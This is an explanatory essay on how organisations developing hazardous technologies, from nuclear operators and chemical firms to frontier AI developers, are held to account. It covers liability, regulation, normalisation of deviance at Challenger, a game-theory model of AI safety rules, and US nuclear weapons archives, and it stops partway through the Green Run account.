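# Accountability of organisations that develop high-risk technologies: who should be constrained and which controls work

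## What it means to hold a dangerous-technology organisation to account

Organisations that develop high-risk technologies include weapons programmes, nuclear operators, chemical companies, aircraft makers and, in recent years, frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A bad decision inside any of them can injure or kill people who had no say in it. Such an organisation is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Through much of the twentieth century, this accountability was weak or missing. States kept weapons work secret, and companies often knew far more about their own plants than any official did. Historians, investigators and economists have since asked who made the dangerous decisions, who could have stopped them, who paid for the damage and which controls changed anything.

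### The parts of the relation

Later writers usually start from the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which Mark Bovens developed for the institutions of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct, a forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum, or overseer, is any person or body outside the decision that can demand information, object, stop the activity or punish. It may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist. There are therefore five parts to look for in any given case: an actor, an overseer, a duty to explain, a judgement and a consequence.

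To be accountable, an organisation must be obliged to explain its conduct. If it can choose when and to whom it explains, it is doing public relations. Bovens also accepts obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits. This is perhaps too generous where the work is dangerous, because the actor can drop them.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who say sanctions must also be possible, though the overseer need not use them or have the power to impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens counts fines, prosecution, resignation, ruinous publicity and a veto over the actor's decision as consequences. For hazardous technologies the stricter view seems right, because a body that can only ask questions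 leaves the decision with the organisation.

An organisation is accountable when someone can demand an explanation from it and impose consequences if the explanation is inadequate. A laboratory that alters dangerous viruses might post every safety test on its website, including three failures of the same air filter. It would be transparent but not accountable if no official had the right to ask why the filter was still in use, the neighbours had no standing in court, and the laboratory lost nothing by carrying on. If the county health officer could summon the director and close the building until the director had a good answer, the laboratory would be accountable even without the website.

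Accountability in this sense comes after the fact. Bovens treats control as the wider category, which also covers the orders, incentives and laws that steer conduct beforehand. Relying on accountability is a problem for technologies whose worst failures are irreversible, since a fine after a nuclear meltdown can't undo the harm. But accountability can also affect decisions beforehand, because people who expect to answer for a decision often change it in advance. Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, objects that describing it in terms of actors and forums blurs the line between accountability and every other constraint on power. He has a point, since a licence condition and parliamentary questioning are different things, but anyone asking who could have prevented a disaster has to look at both.

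Writers on AI have since adopted the definition. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies it to AI systems themselves and finds that people too often cannot question them, let alone sanction them. A company, unlike a model, can pay a fine or lose a licence, so it fits the definition's role of actor more naturally. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adds the standards the overseer judges by. This addition matters for any new technology because its regulator may have no such standards to apply. Bovens thought legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts judge by detailed legal standards.

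### Who might be constrained

A dangerous project usually has several layers, and an overseer could aim at any of them:

- the state as sponsor, which orders or pays for the work and often decides what the public may know about it;
- the agency or programme that runs the work day to day;
- the contractor, a firm or university that works for the agency, sometimes under an indemnity, which is a promise to bear its liability;
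- the parent company, which sets budgets for its subsidiaries and may stand legally apart from their debts;
- the operating firm, which runs the plant or trains the model;
- the directors of that firm, who can replace its managers and decide what they measure;
- its engineers, who are often the first to know of a fault and can seldom stop anything alone.

Outsiders struggle to tell which of these people contributed what, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. An overseer can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone. It could also punish any member for the conduct of all, but Bovens thinks this is hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. He thinks it is fairest to judge each person by their own contribution, though this is surely also the most laborious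 approach.

Punishing an organisation is difficult when it is part of the state. According to Bovens, most European countries in 2007 gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution. Britain, France and the Netherlands allowed local public bodies to be prosecuted, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland also allowed this for central government.

Overseers can also press a company to change how it is run without punishing anyone. In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates such accidents, called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than slips and falls.

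### The controls

Nine controls recur across these industries:

- Under licensing, nobody may begin the activity until an authority has approved it.
- In an inspection, officials enter the site and compare what they find with the rules.
- In a third-party audit, an outside examiner checks the organisation's claims, whoever selects and pays that examiner.
- Liability obliges whoever caused harm to pay for it, and it deters too little if the firm is judgment-proof, with assets smaller than the harm it can cause.
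- Disclosure rules oblige the organisation to publish specified facts, such as accident records, or to hand them to an overseer.
- Under self-regulation, an industry or a company writes rules and enforces them on itself.
- Laws that protect insiders forbid employers to punish staff who report a danger.
- Under treaty inspection, a state admits foreign or international inspectors, so that its own programme has an overseer outside the government.
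- Stop authority is the recognised power to halt an activity, as distinct from the power to warn or advise.

These labels can hide important differences. After 15 people died at its Texas City refinery, BP formed and paid for an 11-member review panel under the former Secretary of State James Baker, on the urgent recommendation of the Chemical Safety Board. This was a third-party audit paid for by the company being examined, yet it found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries. But the panel was working in public view, with a federal board waiting for its findings, and an examiner whom a company hires in a year without a major accident lacks both of those pressures.

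### Why "did it work?" is hard to answer

Most of these controls exist to prevent events that hardly ever happen, so a clean record over a short period is weak evidence of safety. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

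The rule follows from a short calculation. If every plant has the same yearly risk p of a disaster and the years are independent, the chance of no disaster in n plant-years is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk that would still give a one-in-twenty chance of no disaster satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

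If 100 plants run for ten years without a disaster, their combined record of 1,000 plant-years is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as about 3 in 1,000 per plant. At that rate, the 100 plants together would suffer a disaster about every three years. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 10,000, the same plants would have to run for about 300 years without a disaster.

Judging a reform is harder still. Suppose the regulator introduces stricter inspections after year five, and they halve the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. There is then about a 47% chance that no disaster occurs before or after the change, in which case the record looks the same as it would if the inspections had made no difference.

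The figure of 3/n is an upper limit on the risk and does not show what the risk is likely to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that decision-makers who use such a limit in further calculations to be cautious may get worse answers, and recommends starting from whatever else they know. Engineers know something about how often valves and pumps fail, but their estimates can also be wrong, and errors are slow to show up in the operating record. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), nuclear power had by then accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. A standard estimate of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years implied about one such event in that time, but there had been between three and five, depending on how one counts. If the estimate were right, three or more events would still occur by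 chance about 8% of the time, but five or more would occur less than 0.4% of the time. After more than half a century of operation, whether the record contradicted the estimate therefore depended on how the events were counted.

For this reason, researchers usually measure something more common. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) counts every nuclear incident that cost more than 20 million dollars and finds a rate of about 0.0034 per plant per year for 1990 to 2011, or a little over one a year worldwide, which is enough to follow a trend. Other studies use worker injuries, emissions or minor failures. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) is about learning from precursors, the smaller events that can come before an accident.

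Using any such proxy assumes that small failures and large ones have common causes. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption for the American chemical industry in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*. They matched the injury and illness rates of 1,086 facilities with the serious accidents those facilities reported between 1996 and 2000. After adjusting for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site, they found no statistically significant link. Only 53 of the facilities had reported a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or major property damage, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Even so, the result shows that a low injury rate can't be treated as proof that a plant is safe from explosions. BP had made much the same mistake. A U.S. Department of Energy advisory on Texas City (2007) noted that the company had used personal injury rates as an indicator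 of process safety, which gave it false confidence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives provide the most direct evidence of how a decision was made. A memorandum written before anyone knew the outcome shows what officials knew, what they feared and whom they told. But Cirone and Spirling point out in *Turning History into Data* that authors choose what to record, governments choose what to publish, and elites choose what to preserve, so the surviving papers are probably not a random sample. If a file contains no warning, nobody may have given one, or somebody may have destroyed it. Relying on historians adds another selection problem, which Lustick (1996) describes in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, because their accounts of the same period differ and readers have to choose among them.

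Public inquiries can often summon witnesses and demand documents, and they are good at working out who could have stopped an accident but didn't. But they are held because something went wrong, so an inquiry that finds three ignored warnings before an explosion has not examined the plants where managers ignored three warnings and nothing happened. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes showed how much choosing cases by their outcome can affect a study's conclusions. She retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. *Insights and Pitfalls* cautions that critics of this kind of case selection sometimes misunderstand one another about which cases make the right comparison. A study of why one refinery exploded needs a different comparison from a study of refineries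 in general.

Hindsight is the other standing weakness of inquiries. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that people who knew how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, participants judged whether a city should protect a riverside property from flooding, some as if at a hearing before the event and others as if at a trial after the flood. The precaution was supported by 24% of those judging in advance, compared with 56.9% of those judging afterwards (Temple Law School, *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 2023).

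It is less clear how much to discount inquiries for hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski (1991) pooled the earlier studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures, one of them from 2025. An outcome can also be fair evidence about the quality of the decision before it, and *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for not considering this systematically. A plant that has exploded was probably more dangerous than average. It makes sense to discount an inquiry's claim that the danger was obvious much more than its account of who knew what and when.

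Statistical comparisons include plants that had no accidents and can estimate the size of an effect, but the firms being compared often differ to begin with. In the raw figures of Elliott and colleagues, facilities that had suffered a serious accident had injury rates 24% lower than the rest. This was because of the mix of industries, since poultry processors injure many workers but hold fairly small quantities of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants do the reverse. An analyst can adjust for a difference like that if somebody has measured it. Self-selection is harder to deal with. A company may join a voluntary safety scheme because it is already careful, or because it has a bad reputation and wants to deflect criticism, so a comparison of members with non-members partly measures who chose to join.

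Experiments remove that problem by randomly choosing which firms face the new rule. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, researchers changed how factories got and paid their pollution auditors. Random assignment makes the comparison valid within the group studied. Whether the result holds elsewhere depends on how the researchers chose that group, as William & Mary's *Case Selection Module* explains, and many researchers can study only those willing or required to take part. No one will randomly assign reactors to weak oversight to test whether it causes meltdowns, so experimenters measure emissions or honest reporting instead. Readers concerned about catastrophe have to work out for themselves how those measures relate to it.

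## Theory: where responsibility should fall and why organisations drift

Economists and sociologists tend to explain differently why organisations take serious risks. Economists usually assume a firm compares the cost of a precaution with what an accident would cost the firm itself, so their remedy is to make accidents more expensive for the firm. Sociologists who have studied particular disasters often find that the people involved believed they were being careful, and a larger penalty may do little to change that belief.

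### Liability or regulation

A government can make a firm pay for harm after it happens, or it can set safety rules beforehand and enforce them whether or not anyone gets hurt. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the better choice depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

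A firm that faces liability chooses its own precautions, so liability works well when the firm understands its plant better than any official could. Sometimes officials know more. For example, a public agency can pay for a twenty-year study of whether a solvent causes cancer and set a limit for the whole industry, whereas no single manufacturer has much reason to pay for one.

Liability fails if the firm cannot pay for the harm or if nobody sues. Victims may not connect an illness with an exposure thirty years earlier, or may not know they were exposed, as was long true of people whose drinking water DuPont had contaminated.

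Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, whereas inspectors also have to visit plants that would never have had an accident. Shavell (2012) argues that this saving lets courts examine one firm's conduct in more detail than a regulator normally can.

Shavell concludes that liability suits everyday accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. A reactor or a virus laboratory could do far more harm than its owner could pay for, and waiting for an accident before acting doesn't save enough money to justify thousands of deaths. Regulation is difficult because the people who understand a new technology best usually work for the company developing it. A regulator can compel the company to disclose what it knows, but the regulator needs staff who can understand that information.

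Shavell (1983) finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount on its own, and that using both is generally better. Regulation sets a minimum standard for everyone, and the threat of liability gives a firm with unusually high risks a reason to do more.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a judgment-proof firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The measure prevents $50 million of expected harm a year (0.5% of $10 billion), so it is worth its cost. But an owner with only $1 billion in assets would save just $5 million a year in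 expected liability (0.5% of $1 billion), and so would decline it. The measure would pay for itself only if the owner had at least $4 billion to lose.

These calculations assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required this measure, a firm that adopted it would owe nothing after an accident, so adopting it would save the firm the full 1% of its assets each year. A firm with $2 billion would save $20 million, enough to justify the measure, but a firm with $1 billion would save only $10 million and would still decline it. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives poorly funded firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does.

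The same shortage of assets distorts the decision to build the plant. If the plant earns $30 million a year before accident costs, the firm will run it because its expected liability is only $10 million, even though the expected harm to everyone is $100 million.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $100 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. A government can make the cover compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the firm has adopted the safety measure, it can lower the premium from $100 million to $50 million, and the firm will spend $20 million on the measure to get the discount. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no reason to adopt it. Insurers can check fairly easily whether a plant has a particular valve, but they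 struggle to judge how well it trains its operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory cover and minimum assets can also shut out small firms whose work is worthwhile.

### Nuclear liability in the United States

Compulsory insurance also requires someone willing to sell it. In the 1950s American insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for a nuclear plant, and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors while larger claims could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee victims some compensation and to protect the new industry.

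After an accident, the operator's private insurance pays first. If the damage exceeds that coverage, every reactor owner in the country pays into a pool, up to a fixed sum per reactor. Above that limit, the operator, the builders and the suppliers owe the public nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has set no money aside for it. In return for the limit, operators accept strict liability after a serious release of radiation.

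In 1987 the two layers totalled about $660 million (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*): $160 million of private insurance and $5 million from each of about 100 reactors. Congress raised the limits steeply in 1988 and extended the Act to 2065 in 2024. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and an owner can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge. The total is around $16 billion.

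After an accident, the reactor's owner pays the same share into the pool as every other owner, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Dubin and Rothwell modelled when a utility would install control-room and emergency systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made mandatory, without a fixed deadline, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They assumed that the systems would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With a maximum payment of $5 million, an average plant would wait 3.81 years to install them. Raising the maximum to $65 million for everyone would shorten the wait only to 3.58 years, but a 30% discount for plants that had installed the systems would shorten it to 1.65 years. These waits were calculated, not observed in real plants, but they suggest that tying the payment to a firm's own safety gives it a stronger incentive than raising the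 payment for everyone.

Whether the Act is a subsidy depends on what it is compared with. Critics compare it with full insurance, and by that standard the industry gets free cover for all damage above the limit. Defenders point out that operators pay for their own policies and that the government has never had to compensate victims of a commercial reactor accident under the Act. They can also argue that without the pool an operator would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster, so victims might get less.

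It seems fair to call free cover a subsidy, but its size is very uncertain. If an accident would cause $100 billion of damage above the limit, the cover is worth $10 million a year to each reactor when the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and $100,000 when it is 1 in a million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated its value at about $600,000. Insurers may once have thought accidents much more likely than the regulator did. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that private premiums in 1987 implied a yearly chance of a serious accident of about 0.9%, about thirty times the Commission's figure, even if overheads took 60% of the premium.

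### Whether the state would be a safer owner

Ramseyer (2012), in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, argues that a state has no better reasons for care than a private company, even though it can tax its citizens to pay for a disaster. Japanese law, unlike American law, made the operator liable for the full damage. But Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, could lose no more than its net assets, and Ramseyer thinks this made it rational for the company to put reactors on a coast that huge tsunamis strike about once a century. He expects elected governments to behave in much the same way, because most voters want cheap electricity, live far from the reactor and would pay only a small part of the tax bill after a meltdown.

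Ramseyer's own figures don't fit his argument about private owners very well. Two months before the disaster, Tokyo Electric's shares were worth 3.2 trillion yen, or about $40 billion. If the yearly chance of a ruinous tsunami was really 1%, shareholders stood to lose an average of $400 million a year. Protecting the backup power supply would probably have cost much less, so the company should have done it out of self-interest, even though it would never pay for the whole disaster. If the chance was far lower, limited liability explains more of its failure to act, but then the disaster was less predictable than Ramseyer claims.

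Tohoku Electric also fits his argument poorly. The company was worth less than a third as much as Tokyo Electric, so it had less to lose. Yet it built its Onagawa plant on higher ground, and the plant survived the same tsunami.

His claim about governments is harder to test. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, so public ownership does not guarantee safety. But showing that public owners are as careless as private ones would require comparing many plants of both kinds.

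Ramseyer opens with an engineer who ran the Fukushima plant in the 1990s and recalled never having thought about a tsunami. Ramseyer finds this hard to believe. If it is true, it suggests a different explanation, that the people running the plant never considered the danger.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however hard their operators try to prevent them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to intervene. Small failures can therefore combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them.

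Three Mile Island was his leading example. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, and the control room's instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the operators had trained for the faults they expected but never for this combination. They made important decisions based on a mistaken understanding of the reactor.

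Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that these systems need contradictory kinds of management, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises when a system is complex but have to follow central instructions exactly when it is also tightly coupled. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, while chemical plants and aircraft were worth improving. If he is right, the people who decide to build the system most need constraining, since even excellent operators can't make it safe.

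Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. On American aircraft carriers, planes landed about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck. Many of the crew were very young and soon left for other posts, yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a shared commitment to safety. The chain of command ran routine work, but in busy periods decisions passed to whoever knew most. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing, which is a form of stop authority. This arrangement suggests that an organisation can keep central control while letting people on the spot make decisions.

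The two schools are less opposed than they seem, because an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be very rare. Both are also hard to refute. Perrow gave no precise measure of complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to decide that a system had plenty of each. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck. Aircraft carriers also have thousands of landings to learn from, and a navy doesn't lose customers when it pauses flying. A company racing to sell a new technology has neither advantage, so Perrow's pessimism seems the safer starting point there. Scott Sagan tested both schools on the history of American nuclear weapons and also reached conclusions closer to Perrow's.

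### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that cold O-rings would not seal properly. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

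NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was patchy. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves, then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objection.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that by 1986 NASA and Thiokol had come to treat as normal a kind of damage that had once been a clear warning. She rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, decided that enough margin remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. Other flights came back with erosion, some of it worse, and each safe return seemed to confirm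 the earlier judgement.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The people involved largely followed the rules and believed that the launch was safe. As Barkett and colleagues put it, schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Anyone who wanted to stop a flight now had to show that it was unsafe, whereas previously engineers had to show that it was safe.

If Vaughan is right, liability can fail to deter even a firm with enough assets to pay. The firm multiplies the cost of an accident by the probability it believes in, and after years of drift that probability can be badly wrong. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management's figure was as low as 1 in 100,000. Managers who believed their own figure would give any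 penalty a thousandth of the weight that the engineers' figure implied. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, so the engineers were about right.

Punishing the individuals who approved the launch would probably have changed little, because their successors would have inherited the same schedule and the same idea of acceptable risk. It would be more useful to put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed, and to give the authority to stop to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them upwards by a route that bypasses the managers under pressure.

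Individuals may still have been to blame. Thiokol's engineers worked in the same culture and still saw the danger that night, and the managers who overruled them had heard their reasons. A firm that had deliberately taken a calculated risk could also claim afterwards that its standards had merely drifted. Documents written before the accident are probably the best way to tell the difference. It is also unclear how often drift ends in disaster, because Vaughan studied a case that was already known to have ended in one, and Barkett and colleagues accept the same limit for the three accidents they examine.

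### When two firms share the work

Many products pass through several firms, and a rule aimed at one of them can change what the others do. In AI, one company typically trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this arrangement as a game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They find that a weak safety rule that applies only to the company adapting the model can make the product less safe than having no rule.

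In the simplest version, the developer moves first and brings the product to a safety level b₀. The downstream firm then raises it to b₁. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, and the developer gets a share d of it. With the other constants set to 1, the payoffs are:

- developer: d·b₁ − b₀²
- downstream firm: (1 − d)·b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. One more unit of safety then brings each firm half a unit of revenue, while the marginal cost of contributing x is 2x, so each firm stops at x = 0.25. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

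Suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49. Without the rule, that firm adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so the developer loses revenue if it contributes less. Under the rule, the developer can contribute nothing, and the downstream firm must supply all 0.49. This costs the downstream firm 0.2401, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in the market. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

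A lower floor can reduce safety further. With a floor of 0.38, the developer still earns slightly more by contributing nothing, and safety drops to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some floor below the unregulated safety level will reduce safety in this way.

A floor above the unregulated level can't backfire, but it can put nearly all the work on the downstream firm. With a floor of 0.6 and an equal split, the developer contributes only about 0.05 and the downstream firm earns nothing.

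Rules for both firms work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The firms couldn't have relied on a voluntary promise, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the downstream firm would have earned more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. A binding rule prevents this, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

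In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the downstream-only rule to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but exempts their suppliers. He stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It assumes that firms comply fully and that safer products bring in more money, and it leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The assumption about revenue matters most for catastrophic risks. If customers won't pay for protection against a disaster that would mainly hurt other people, the developer may invest nothing in preventing it even without a rule, and a weak downstream rule then can't reduce that investment.

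## Archives of the United States nuclear weapons programme

From 1947 until the start of 1975, one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made the United States' nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and set the safety rules for both. The government has since opened many of the files from the Commission's early years. They include memoranda in which officials told one another why they were taking a risk and why they were hiding it, so researchers have to guess at their motives less than usual.

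### One agency with every role

The Army ran the wartime bomb project as the Manhattan Engineer District. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress transferred the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. This settled the argument about whether generals should run atomic energy, but left the same body responsible for production and safety. The commissioners controlled the country's plutonium and the plants that made it, and decided how much radiation those plants could release. No outside inspector checked the result. In 1954 Congress let private firms own reactors and told the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it.

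Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The Commission had to keep the committee fully informed, and the committee could read secret papers and controlled nearly all atomic legislation. These were strong powers, but most of the committee's members wanted more bombs and more reactors, and the rest of Congress seldom knew enough to object. In 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to build it anyway.

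The Act also made almost all information about weapons and plutonium production secret from the moment anyone created it, unless the Commission chose to release it. The Commission therefore decided what its critics could read. In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to go through the files. The *ACHRE Report* (1995) found that Commission officials had privately cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for secrecy, while saying publicly that only national security could justify it. Some of the rules for withholding information were also secret.

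Contractors ran the weapons plants and laboratories. DuPont built Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state, and operated it until General Electric took over in 1946. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The government reimbursed the contractors' costs and bore their liability, an indemnity that later came under the Price-Anderson Act. A contractor with this indemnity, however rich, has as little to lose from an accident as a firm too poor to pay damages.

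### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a glass vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed some plutonium. The laboratory's health director, Louis Hempelmann, pumped his stomach but had no way to tell how much was left in his body. Hundreds of workers would soon be handling plutonium, and everyone involved knew that women who had painted watch dials with radium had later developed bone disease and cancer. The obvious way to calibrate a test for plutonium in the body was to give somebody a known dose and measure how much they excreted in urine and faeces. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, 11 of them at the University of Rochester and the rest in Chicago, California and Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

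The Advisory Committee could trace the authorisation through a series of memos. In August 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, approved research on detection but wrote that he would prefer any human experiments to be done elsewhere. In March 1945 urine tests suggested that some workers were near or above the limit for plutonium in the body. Hempelmann proposed injecting a hospital patient, and Oppenheimer forwarded the idea with his "personal endorsement" to Colonel Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's medical director. The people who approved the experiment therefore also needed its results.

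When the Commission investigated in 1974, it found 16 of the 18 patients' charts, and only one contained any record of consent. That patient was the only one injected after April 1947, when the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, began to require documented consent and some prospect of medical benefit.

Wilson's rule was a real reform, but it also gave officials a reason to hide earlier experiments. The Advisory Committee found that the Commission would declassify only experiments that met the new conditions, which the earlier injections did not. In December 1946, the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director had recommended releasing one of the reports because it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules protected. A declassification officer refused two months later, warning of "a devastating lawsuit". When scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, said that release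 would not harm the national interest, the Commission refused again. Another 1947 memorandum, which Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reprinted in part, set out a policy of classifying documents on human experiments that might turn the public against the work or lead to lawsuits.

The public could not obtain the main report on the injections until 1971, although safety officers across the industry relied on its data. In 1973 researchers working for the Commission examined surviving patients without telling them why. Officials told the families of dead patients that the inquiries concerned past medical treatment.

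Redress came about half a century after the injections. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome published the identities of several patients, and President Clinton apologised in 1995. By the end of 1996 the government had settled with the 16 families who had come forward, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*. The Advisory Committee could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient. It recommended payment because officials had kept the injections secret to avoid embarrassment or liability, which denied the patients any chance to sue. It also held the Manhattan District, the Commission, their officials and the doctors accountable for moral wrongs. Accountability was still limited, since taxpayers bore the cost and no court or agency ever punished the people who had planned the injections.

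### The Green Run

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, so the Air Force needed a source to practise detecting, but filters at the Hanford plutonium plant had made its emissions too faint. On 25 October 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric agreed that Hanford would release more gas. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's radiation safety division, gave the final go-ahead on the evening of 2 December, though the weather did not meet the plan's requirements. He later said that nobody had pressed him to approve the release.

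Hanford normally let its used fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. For this "Green Run" the operators waited only 16 days. Iodine-131, the most dangerous of the gases, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it remained, compared with less than a two-thousandth after 90 days. The operators also switched off the scrubbers, which usually caught about nine-tenths of the iodine. Roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the chimney, almost certainly more than on any other day in Hanford's history. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) put the total, including other gases, at almost 28,000 curies.

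The gases then hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on nearby plants reached 400 times the level that Hanford considered safe for livestock over the long term. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to staff "negligible" but wrote that the safety divisions would resist a repeat. No one yet knew that people, especially children, take in most of their radioactive iodine through milk. Healy told the Advisory Committee that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known.

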